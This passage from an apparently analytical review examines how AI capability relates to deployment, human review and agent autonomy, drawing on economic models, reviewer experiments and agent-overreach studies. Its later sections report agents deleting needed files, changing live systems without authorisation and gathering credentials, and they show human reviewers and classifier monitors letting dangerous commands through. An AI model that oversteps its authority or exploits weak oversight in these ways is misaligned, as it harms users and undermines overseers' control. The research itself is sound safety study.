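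Choi calls the function a(θ) authority exposure. It represents the data access, reach into other systems and power to act that come with each deployed unit. The main model assumes a(θ) = θ, so an AI that is twice as capable has twice the authority. Choi describes this assumption as "a scope condition, not an empirical regularity", meant for firms whose access controls have fallen behind their AI, and notes that no existing dataset records how much authority firms grant at each level of capability.

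The firm's best choice follows in two steps. One more unit of security spending lowers the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)², and the firm keeps spending until that saving has dropped to one unit. If λθ is 1 or less, even the first unit saves too little, and the firm spends nothing. Otherwise it spends

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

The breach probability is then 1/√(λθ). It does not depend on how widely the firm deploys, because the firm raises its security spending in step with deployment. Putting this spending back into the profit function and choosing the best α gives

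α* = μ + θ(1 − λ) if λθ ≤ 1

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ) if λθ > 1

While the firm spends nothing on security, an extra unit of capability adds 1 to the value of each deployed unit and λ to its expected breach loss. If λ is above 1, the loss grows faster than the value, so the firm cuts back. Once it does spend on security, each deployed unit costs it √(λθ) in remaining breach loss and √(λθ) − 1 in defence. Together these rise by √(λ/θ) for each extra unit of capability, which is more than 1 while θ is below λ and less than 1 afterwards. Deployment therefore falls until capability reaches λ, then rises. If λ is 1 or less, deployment never falls. (Choi also assumes that λ is below μ + 1, because otherwise the firm would stop deploying AI altogether at some levels of capability.)

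With λ = 1.25 and μ = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Capability θ | Deployment α* | Authority in use, α* × θ | Breach probability | Expected breach loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 3.38 | 0.52 | 2.18 |

A breach probability of 1 means that the firm leaves the AI-related part of its systems undefended, not that a firm-wide breach is certain.

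Between the first two rows, the firm cuts deployment by 14 per cent, yet its expected breach loss rises by 71 per cent because each unit still in use carries two and a half times as much authority. Narrower deployment therefore need not mean less risk, and counting only the departments that use AI would make the firm look more cautious. For a risk estimate, exposure is closer to the authority in use than to the breadth of deployment. Its elasticity is about 0.8 between the first two rows and 1.5 between the last two.

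Reducing deployment as capability rises can lower risk if the firm had little reason to deploy AI in the first place. With a readiness of 0.3 instead of 1, the same rise in capability from 0.5 to 1.25 cuts deployment from 0.175 to 0.05 and expected loss from 0.11 to 0.06. Readiness does not affect the level of capability at which deployment starts to increase, but it can determine whether risk rises or falls as capability approaches that level.

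Choi also tries a(θ) = θ^g, where the exponent g sets how quickly authority per unit grows with capability. (Choi writes γ, but g avoids confusion with the elasticity of total exposure.) An exponent of zero describes a firm that gives each AI system only the access its task requires, however capable the system is. Deployment then always rises with capability, and the paradox disappears.

Capability and risk remain linked, however. With λ = 1.25, μ = 1 and an exponent of zero, a firm with capability 3 deploys 2.76 units, compared with 1.13 when authority grows with capability, because tighter permissions per system make AI more attractive to use. It also spends less on security, 0.33 instead of 1.06, because each unit could do less damage. Its expected breach loss rises from 2.18 to 3.09, but its profit is about six times as high, so it would accept the extra risk.

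A firm facing the paradox might also refuse a better model. Profit at the best level of deployment is α*²/2, so a better model that led the firm to deploy less would also lower its profit. To illustrate, Choi takes IBM's 2024 figures for the cost of a data breach by industry and scales them so that the global average is λ = 1. With μ = 2, upgrading from capability 0.5 to 2 raises profit for retail (λ = 0.71) and industrial firms (1.14) but lowers it for financial (1.25) and healthcare firms (2.00). The ranking of industries comes from data, but which of them gain from the upgrade depends on the scaling, as Choi acknowledges. Competition could push firms to upgrade anyway, which Choi mentions but does not model.

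A firm may be far less cautious than outsiders would want. Suppose a breach at a financial firm costs other people as much as it costs the firm. At capability 2, the firm would choose a deployment of 1.84, while a regulator who could control only deployment would choose 0.26. A regulator who could also make the firm improve its defences would not need to cut deployment so far.

The model leaves out AI that helps with defence, which would weaken the paradox, and attackers who pursue better targets, which would strengthen it. It also covers only break-ins by outsiders. Security spending might do little to stop an agent that does something harmful on its own.

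### Review that costs more than the errors it prevents

A firm can also limit an agent's autonomy by having people review its actions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple formula for how much review is worth paying for. Some letters take new meanings in it: a is the share of actions that an agent takes without human review, c is the cost of reviewing one action, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors can spread from one unreviewed action to the next, and β sets how strongly they do. The expected cost per action is

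T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Raising a saves c in review and adds h + 2βha in harm. The two balance at

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

The firm should review everything if the harm per action is at least the cost of review, and nothing if the formula gives a value above 1.

Darapaneni and colleagues use β = 1.5. At that value, an agent whose harm per action is 0.8 of the review cost should take only 8 per cent of its actions without review. For a low-stakes agent, they put the unreviewed share at 78 per cent and describe the harm per action as a third of the review cost. However, 78 per cent corresponds to 0.3 of the review cost, and exactly one third would give 67 per cent.

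Suppose a better model reduces harm per action from 0.3c to 0.25c, leaving aside the spread of errors. The best unreviewed share then rises from 78 to 100 per cent. With the spread of errors included, harm per unreviewed action before the improvement is 0.3 × (1 + 1.5 × 0.78), or 0.65c, which averages 0.51c over all actions. After the improvement, the average is 0.25 × 2.5, or 0.63c. Total harm rises by 24 per cent because the firm responds to the safer model by no longer reviewing its actions. The firm is still better off, since its combined cost of review and harm falls from 0.73c to 0.63c.

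This is arithmetic on a conceptual formula, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated its parameters for a real deployment. But the increase in harm does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. Putting a* back into the harm term gives

Total harm per action = (c² − h²) / (4βh)

As long as the firm reviews some actions and leaves others unreviewed, total harm rises as the harm per action, h, falls. With β = 1.5, reducing h from 0.8c to 0.25c raises total harm more than eightfold, from 0.075c to 0.625c. At that point the firm no longer reviews any actions, so further reductions in h also reduce total harm, but h would have to fall to 0.03c before total harm returned to 0.075c.

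The result relies heavily on the assumption that a reviewed action does no harm. If review instead prevented only half the harm of each action it covers, a cost-minimising firm would already leave 94 per cent of actions unreviewed at h = 0.3c, and the same improvement to 0.25c would lower total harm by about 10 per cent. Better AI is most likely to raise total harm where human review works well and the firm can save a lot by dropping it.

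It is also unclear whether greater capability lowers h. Making fewer mistakes lowers it, but taking on bigger jobs may raise it, because each mistake matters more. Capability could also affect the cost of review. A better agent might write longer and more intricate code. If that makes each action cost 15 per cent more to review, the firm raises the unreviewed share from 78 to 94 per cent, even though the agent is no safer, and total harm rises by about 35 per cent.

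Darapaneni and colleagues add two limits to the firm's choice. The law may require human review of certain decisions, such as some with legal effects on a person, whatever the review costs. The firm may also have too few reviewers. A team that can review 220 actions a day covers 22 per cent of 1,000 daily actions but only 11 per cent of 2,000, so autonomy can rise just because the agent works faster.

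The formula shows how much a firm should review to minimise its costs. It predicts behaviour only if firms follow it, and Darapaneni and colleagues suspect that some set their approval gates by convenience. A firm that pays for only part of the harm its agent does to customers or suppliers would act as if h were lower, and so would review less than the formula recommends for the full harm.

### Keeping a person in charge to keep them working

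In both models so far, the firm's spending determines how much protection it gets. But a reviewer can also decide how hard to try. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study a manager who wants a good project chosen and can let either an employee or an AI make the final decision. The AI identifies the manager's favourite project with probability q, its quality. (The paper writes E for q, but E stands for exposure in a risk product.) The employee can also work out which projects are good, with a probability that rises with effort, but dislikes making the effort. The employee's favourite project differs slightly from the manager's.

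If the employee has the final say, his effort gets him his own preferred option instead of whatever the AI would have found. If the AI has the final say, his effort matters only when the AI finds nothing. He therefore works harder when he has the final say, and under either arrangement he works less as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues describe the danger that people "fall asleep at the wheel".

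An example with invented numbers shows the manager's dilemma. Her favourite project is worth 100 to her, and the employee's favourite is worth 90 to her. The employee gets half as much benefit from her favourite as from his own. Without an AI, he would find the answer 80 per cent of the time. The cost of his effort rises with the square of the effort, as in one of the paper's examples.

| AI quality q | Employee's success rate if he decides | Employee's success rate if the AI decides | Value to manager if employee decides | Value to manager if the AI decides |
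|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | – | 72 | – |
| 0.2 | 72% | 64% | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 74 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 8% | 90 | 90.7 |

At a quality of 0.5, the manager keeps the employee in charge, because giving the AI the final say would reduce his effort too much. She gives the AI the final say once quality passes 0.875. In general, the AI should always have the final say once its probability of finding her favourite project is at least as high as the value of the employee's favourite relative to hers (0.9 in this example).

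In the row for 0.2, the manager would be better off with no AI, because it finds too little to make up for the effort it discourages. Athey and colleagues conclude that a manager may prefer an AI that is less reliable than technology allows, or even one biased towards projects the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid its choice. These are theoretical possibilities, and a company that deliberately made its AI worse might struggle to keep its customers.

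For a risk estimate, the most useful result is that formal authority and actual effort can change at different times. As the manager goes from no AI to one of quality 0.5, the employee keeps the final say, but his success rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent. A record of who approves decisions would show no change. In the basic model, however, the AI makes no recommendation when it doesn't know the answer, and it never recommends a bad project. Lower effort therefore means that the manager misses good projects, but it never lets an AI error through.

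### When workers stop checking

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker whose AI can make errors. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and leave the result unchecked, or give it to the AI and put some effort into verifying the result. If he finds an error, he redoes the task himself. He weighs success against his own effort, while his employer cares more about success and less about the worker's effort.

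In the basic model, each additional task he delegates brings him the same gain or loss, so he delegates everything or nothing. If he delegates, he checks only when the first bit of checking is worth its cost:

AI error rate × gain from redoing a failed task × share of errors found per unit of effort > cost of a unit of effort

Here the gain and the cost are the worker's own. A better AI has a lower error rate, which makes the left-hand side smaller. At some point checking is no longer worthwhile for him, even if his employer still wants him to do it.

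In the paper's illustrative example, a worker succeeds at 75 per cent of tasks and the AI at 65 per cent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. For a fast worker who is poor at spotting AI errors, the burden of doing a task by hand is 1. Delegating removes that burden but lowers his expected benefit by 14 × 0.10, or 1.4, so he keeps working by hand.

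Now suppose the AI's success rate rises to 70 per cent. Delegating costs the employer only 14 × 0.05, or 0.7, in lost success, so he hands over everything. The first unit of checking would bring him 0.30 × 9.5 × 0.2, or 0.57, and cost 1, so he doesn't check. The AI has improved, but failures rise from 25 to 30 per cent of tasks. He switches to delegating when the AI's success rate passes about 68 per cent, and failures then jump to 32 per cent. His payoff drops below what it was with manual work and does not recover until the AI succeeds about 74 per cent of the time.

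A colleague who is much better at finding errors (0.5 on the paper's measure of checking skill, compared with 0.1 for the first worker) responds differently. He already delegates and checks when the AI succeeds at 65 per cent of tasks. When it improves to 70 per cent, he checks less and finds 41 per cent of its errors instead of 45 per cent. But the AI makes fewer errors, so the share of tasks with an undetected error still falls, from 19 to 18 per cent. He stops checking only when the AI's success rate reaches about 90 per cent. The same AI improvement therefore raises the first worker's failure rate and lowers the colleague's, and an employer who measured only average checking effort would miss the difference.

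Huang and colleagues find that the sharp switch becomes more gradual if partial delegation has costs, but that workers can still delegate too much. Workers delegate more when they overestimate the AI and keep more work for themselves when they underestimate it. They verify more if the employer pays them for observable checking, but the employer has to be able to tell real checking from a quick click on "approve".

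Huang and colleagues also apply the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched expert labels on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases (45 per cent). The AI alone did so in 14 cases (37 per cent), and the clinician with the AI's output did so in 15 (40 per cent) while spending about a third less time per case. The gap between working alone and working with the AI is only two cases, which is weak evidence that this clinician is an example of the worker who does worse with help. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model to data, and it cannot show that people generally behave this way. Experiments that vary the AI's quality and measure reviewers' effort are a better test.

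### The predicted sign of the link

| Model | What a better AI changes | Sign of the link between capability and exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Choi | How widely the firm deploys AI, and how much authority each unit carries | Negative for breadth of deployment while θ is below λ, if λ is above 1; total authority in use may still rise |
| Darapaneni and colleagues | The share of actions that nobody reviews | Positive if the better AI does less harm per action; negative if it does more and review costs the same |
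| Athey and colleagues | Who has the final say, and how hard the employee works | Positive, with a sudden transfer of authority; effort falls before and after it |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether workers delegate, and how much they check | Mostly positive, with sudden jumps in delegation and a gradual or sudden end to checking |

These predictions can all be true of the same company. It might use AI in fewer departments, give each system wider permissions and have its staff check less of the output. A study that measured only one of these would find a negative or positive link between capability and autonomy, depending on which one it measured.

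The positive predictions about review mostly concern an AI that becomes more reliable at its ordinary work. If a model becomes better at breaking into servers but no more reliable, an unreviewed action could do more harm, so a firm following the review-cost formula would review the model more. New models often improve in both ways. If a new model made half as many harmful mistakes but each did twice the damage, h would be unchanged, and the firm would not change the agent's autonomy.

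## Experiments on human checking and on agents' permissions

Several of the economic models predict that people check an AI's work less as it improves. Companies can rarely confirm this from their records, because a better AI model tends to arrive with new tasks and staff. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people better or worse AI and keep everything else the same. They can also run different AI models with identical permissions, or one model inside several products, and count the harmful actions.

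### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the prediction with 181 professional recruiters hired from an online freelance platform. The experiment was pre-registered, with its hypotheses and main analyses recorded before it began. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job, one at a time, and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications drew on an OECD survey whose measurements of people's mathematical skills supplied the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

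The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters practised on four applications alone and eight with the AI, getting feedback on each, before the 32 that counted. After 19 people were excluded for failing an attention check, 5,184 decisions remained. For each AI, the table shows the averages of the group without AI plus that AI's estimated effects.

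| AI's own accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent 38 per cent less time on each application than those with the 75 per cent AI, a difference far too large to put down to chance. But they opened about as many sections of each application (8.2 clicks against 8.7), so there is little sign that recruiters with the weaker AI used the extra time to look up more information. They may have spent some of it on disagreements with the AI, since a competent recruiter disagrees more often with an AI that makes more mistakes.

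Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI made recruiters less accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker than that on time. Accuracy on the yes-or-no decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiter's confidence. Recruiters averaged 7.37 on that scale with the weaker AI and 7.16 with the better one (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). A safer conclusion is that ten extra points of AI accuracy did not improve the decisions.

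The 85 per cent AI working alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points. Recruiters also overruled the near-perfect AI about 15 per cent of the time, and were almost always wrong to do so. They were still reviewing the AI's answers, and a company that cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to remove them. Removing them would also raise exposure, but through a deliberate decision to drop review.

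The results do not give a usable elasticity. The time per application dropped by more than a third when the AI's error rate fell from 25 to 15 per cent, but did not change when the error rate fell from 15 to under 1 per cent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that checking time falls linearly with the logarithm of the error rate. On that scale the step from 15 to 1 per cent is about five times as large as the step from 25 to 15, so checking time should have dropped much further. Perhaps it couldn't, because reading an application and answering takes nearly 19 seconds whatever the AI recommends.

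The experiment is also fairly old. The working paper is undated, but its file is stamped July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Software engineers had written the prediction algorithms for an earlier study, and the AI offered one recommendation per application. It did not write fluent explanations or carry out long tasks that a reviewer would have to retrace. The result is good evidence that reviewers can respond to an AI's quality, but it is a weak basis for estimating how much reviewers of today's agents do so.

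### Experiments with language models

More recent experiments use generative AI, but they tend not to measure how checking changes with accuracy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) randomised the error rate and measured willingness to use the tool at all. The 577 participants, all American adults, watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the intended diagram. A random price determined whether each bid succeeded, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

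People therefore used the tool more when it was more reliable, but the response was weak. If participants had expected the success rate they had just seen, the chance would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, yet bids fell by only 6 cents. A 1 per cent rise in the observed success rate went with a rise of about 0.4 per cent in the bid. This is only a loose guide to what companies do, since the stakes were a few cents and participants had to write their own prompts, which many may have doubted they could do well. Errors on easy diagrams did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones, contrary to what Anthis and colleagues expected.

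*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) comes closer to measuring checking. It counted how often people clicked on links or searched the web while using a language model's answers to make decisions. When the model gave no indication of uncertainty, people did not check its wrong answers significantly more than its right ones. With one of the displays that did indicate uncertainty, they searched more when the answer was wrong, averaging 0.34 web searches compared with 0.16 when it was right. People seem to check when they see a sign that they should, and a wrong answer that looks like a right one gives no such sign. A better model could therefore lead people to check less overall without helping them find the errors that remain.

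An AI's suggestions can do little to help people on difficult questions that the AI itself gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 questions from a low-confidence subset, where human judgement was most needed. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Participants who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

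People do better when asked to verify each output, but they still don't do well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They rejected 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They caught 29 per cent of ratings that were wrong by two points and 55 per cent of those wrong by four. If stronger AI makes smaller or subtler mistakes, reviewers could catch a smaller share of them even if they try just as hard.

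*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the full record of an agent's steps. Participants missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A company that judged its review process by speed or by reviewers' confidence would have concluded that it could now safely grant the agent more autonomy.

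### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest of these tests of human checking. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve individual actions. Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

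Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which suggests fatigue or habit. The test did not compare better and worse agents, so it does not directly show whether capability affects checking. Capability could still matter indirectly, because an agent that can work for hours makes more requests in a session, and testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after many requests. It is uncertain how much of the decline is due to fatigue, because Anthropic does not report placing the dangerous command at random points, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

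When reviewers went from catching 17 per cent of dangerous commands to catching 5 per cent, the share that got past review rose from 83 to 95 per cent, so exposure increased by only about 14 per cent. If a careful reviewer who caught 95 per cent of dangerous commands began to catch only 83 per cent, the same 12-point drop would let through 3.4 times as many.

The company also ran the dangerous commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so 110 would have passed both checks. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes that people and the classifier err independently, predicts 100. The actual number is about 10 per cent higher because the two checks are slightly prone to missing the same commands.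 Since the testers missed 86.4 per cent of the commands, the actual number could have been at most 16 per cent higher than the prediction (1/0.864 is about 1.16).

Ordinary users may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they did not know what the evaluation was about. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the figures to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscriptions from 14 August, a change that lets its product run for longer without interruption. The post does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test, and readers would need that figure to judge the classifier's 89 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to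 production systems themselves.

The testers may have failed partly because their targets were rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and argues that checking can therefore become more expensive as AI becomes more accurate. Automated screening might help by removing harmless requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model screened 18 actions of an AI assistant, of which 7 went beyond the assigned task. It allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. Screening therefore raised the share of bad requests among those the user had to review from 7 in 18 to 7 in 10. In real work bad requests are far rarer, and the user would have no chance to catch any that the screening model wrongly allowed.

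It remains unclear what users are thinking when they respond to permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) reports that no study had yet examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests as they arise. A user who approves a dangerous command because she trusts the agent may read even less when the model improves, while one who only wants to dismiss the prompt was already not reading.

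### Missing instructions and available actions

Experiments on people concern the chance that a harmful action gets past review. How often agents attempt such actions is a separate matter, and it turns out to depend heavily on what the agent knows about its own permissions. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, gave legitimate office and technical tasks to five AI models in a simulated environment. They switched three conditions on or off:

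- Goal pressure added urgency, such as an imminent release date, without changing what the agent was allowed to do.
- Degraded constraints meant that, partway through the task, a summary replaced the agent's record of its instructions and earlier steps. The summary kept the goal and the progress so far but dropped the prohibitions.
- An unsafe opportunity was a working tool that would take the agent beyond its authority. The permitted way to finish the task always remained open.

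This is a factorial design, which tests every combination of conditions so that the effect of each can be separated from the effects of the others. The three conditions give eight combinations, and each of the five models attempted six tasks five times under every combination, for a total of 1,200 runs. A run counted as a violation only if an unauthorised action took effect in the simulation.

In another of the study's tasks, an operator told the agent to prepare a plan for undoing a failed software release, but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. The check failed. The agent asked the owner for authorisation when its summary still included the prohibition, but the same model changed the live system when the prohibition was missing.

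Averaged over goal pressure, with 300 runs in each cell, the factorial study found these violation rates:

| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints intact | 0% | 9.3% |
| Constraints missing | 0% | 55% |

Multiplying the two influences fits the results far better than adding them. Removing the constraints raises the violation rate about sixfold where there is an opportunity, and makes no difference where there is none. Adding the separate effects, 9.3 percentage points for the opportunity and zero for the missing constraints, would give a combined rate of about 9 per cent, but the actual rate was six times that. In a model that treats risk as a product, the missing constraints raise propensity and the available tool supplies the exposure.

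Half of this fit is true by definition, however. A violation required an unauthorised action to take effect, which was impossible without an unsafe tool, so the zeros in the left-hand column were inevitable. The informative comparison is between 9.3 and 55 per cent. The experiment also cannot show that doubling the opportunities doubles the violations, which is the assumption behind a risk product, because the opportunity was either present or absent.

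Goal pressure had a smaller effect. When constraints were missing and an unsafe action was available, it raised the violation rate from 49 to 61 per cent, though the rate fell slightly for one of the five models.

Ying and colleagues then tried ten new tasks with all three conditions switched on, and 62 per cent of 250 runs ended in a violation. When they repeated those runs with the constraints intact, there were no violations. They also tested whether summarising was the problem. On four of the ten tasks, summaries that kept the prohibitions led to no violations in 100 runs, while summaries that dropped them led to violations in 87 per cent of runs. Keeping the constraints in view greatly reduced violations, but the 9.3 per cent in the first set of tasks shows that it does not always prevent them.

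These results suggest a link between propensity and exposure that does not depend on a model's motives. Agents summarise their history when it grows too long, so those on long tasks are more likely to lose a prohibition. Long tasks also tend to offer more opportunities to do harm. Suppose that half of a company's agents do short tasks, keep their prohibitions and meet one opportunity each, while the other half do long tasks, lose their prohibitions and meet ten. These numbers of opportunities are invented, but the rates of 9.3 and 55 per cent are measured. If those rates applied to each opportunity, the average agent would commit 2.8 violations. Multiplying the average rate (32 per cent) by the average number of opportunities (5.5) gives only 1.8.

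The size of this effect in practice depends on how often real summaries omit prohibitions. The study did not measure this, because the researchers chose what to leave out. It is also debatable how much to blame an agent for violating an instruction it no longer has. The 55 per cent perhaps best measures how readily these models assume they have authority that nobody has mentioned.

### Four coding products and six models

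If missing instructions can change behaviour this much, the software around a model might matter more than the model itself. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six models inside four coding products, testing 15 of the 24 possible pairings in about 7,500 runs. The 500 tasks were harmless requests that an agent could complete without overstepping. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder. A cautious agent deletes the two junk files and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the company's production passwords. A run counted as overeager if the agent took at least one unauthorised action.

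Three of the models ran in all four products:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Average | 11.2% | 7.2% | 11.0% | |

Average rates of overstepping differ ninefold between products and by a factor of about 1.6 between models. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. An analyst who measured a model's propensity to overstep in one product and used the figure for another could therefore be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

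Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to permission design. OpenHands follows an ask-to-continue approach, while the other three products are more permissive by default. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of permission design. The permission gates were disabled during the runs, and the products also differ in built-in instructions and tools. OpenHands had twice as long to finish each task, and its rates exclude runs that timed out. Running one product with several permission settings would be a cleaner test.

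Part of the gap could also come from the automatic scoring. Two people re-examined 50 runs and confirmed 19 of the 25 that the scoring rules had marked as overeager. The false alarms were concentrated in one type of task, involving files that can change between an agent's check and its action. In a repeat of the experiment, that type accounted for many of Claude Code's violations and none of OpenHands's. Excluding it lowers Claude Code's overall violation rate in the repeat from 12.4 to about 10.5 per cent, while OpenHands's stays near 2.4 per cent, so most of the difference remains.

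The study gives weaker support to the finding about missing constraints. In 76 pairs of tasks run in Claude Code, removing an explicit statement of what the user had authorised raised the overeager rate from 0–4 per cent to 16–21 per cent, depending on the model. Across the broader set of 500 tasks, which also varied the wording and the files, the difference shrank to about 3 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Qu and colleagues describe the larger figure as an upper bound. Explicit limits probably help, but how much seems to depend on the task.

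Some of the violations are cases of acquired exposure. In the repeat experiment, on tasks that tempted agents to collect passwords or keys they had no authority to use, Claude Code committed violations in 27 per cent of runs, Codex CLI in 17 per cent, OpenHands in 10 per cent and Gemini CLI in 9 per cent.

*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with four agent frameworks and five models, found overeager behaviour in 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs. The follow-up adapted its sampling to earlier results to draw out overeager behaviour, so its figure does not show that agents became worse between the two studies. Neither study's figure estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

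### Stronger models with the same permissions

Neither *The Missing Boundary* nor *Overeager Coding Agents* shows stronger models doing more harm when permissions are equal. Neither paper was designed to test this, and neither reports time horizons for the models it tested, but their results allow some rough comparisons.

In the coding study, how models rank by overeager rate depends on the product. Of the three shared models, Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI, while in Gemini CLI the three were statistically indistinguishable. If capability drove the behaviour, the order should have varied less between products. The closest to a direct comparison of capability is between two models from one family in the same product. The stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, overstepped in 16.9 per cent of runs, and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash in 13.9 per cent. With 500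 runs each, that gap could well be due to chance.

Counting violations can also mislead about harm. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager more than twice as often as GLM-4.6, but the scoring recorded 14 critical violations for Sonnet and 39 for GLM. If violations are weighted by damage, GLM may have been the more dangerous model.

The five models in the Tencent study all had the same tools, and their violation rates in the factorial experiment ranged from 9.6 to 25 per cent. A crude way to gauge their competence is the share of runs in which a model stayed within its authority but failed to finish the job. The two models with the fewest such failures (5 and 6 per cent) also had the lowest violation rates, and the two with the most (15 and 33 per cent) had the highest. This hints at a negative link between competence and propensity, but five models are too few to establish one, and failing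 to finish a task may reflect caution as much as a lack of skill.

Both studies also had little chance of detecting an effect of capability on success. Deleting a file or approving a refund takes a single command once the tool is available, and all of these models can issue one. Weak and strong models therefore both succeed with probability close to 1 when they try, so the differences between them mostly reflect how often they try. Capability would matter more for harms that take many difficult steps, where a weak model fails halfway. To measure its effect, researchers would need to give models with known time horizons the same product and permissions, along with opportunities to cause harm that range from a single command to several hours of skilled work.

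## Usage records of deployed agents

Experiments can hold an agent's permissions fixed, but they cannot show which permissions people would choose to grant. Companies that sell agents have records of those choices from millions of real sessions. However, models, users, products and tasks were all changing while the companies collected the records.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but on the API they saw only individual tool calls (actions such as running a command or sending a message), which they could not join into sessions. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading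 the underlying data.

The main measure is the length of a turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable.

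Growth in the longest turns adds less to total running time than it might seem to. If 1,000 turns lasted 45 seconds each, the total would be 12.5 hours. Adding 20 minutes to the longest turn would increase that total by less than 3 per cent, and adding 20 minutes to each of the ten longest would increase it by 27 per cent. Both percentages would be lower in practice, because the average turn is longer than the 45-second median.

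Long turns may still account for much of the risk, since people seem to watch complicated work less closely. On the public API, 13 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks had no human involvement, compared with 33 per cent for highly complex ones such as writing a compiler. Both shares are probably too low, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Turn length is also only a rough measure of exposure, because it depends on how fast the model produces text. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. If producing text took up all of a 45-minute turn, the same turn would take 18 minutes in fast mode but include as many actions and as many chances to do harm.

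### Does granted autonomy lag behind capability?

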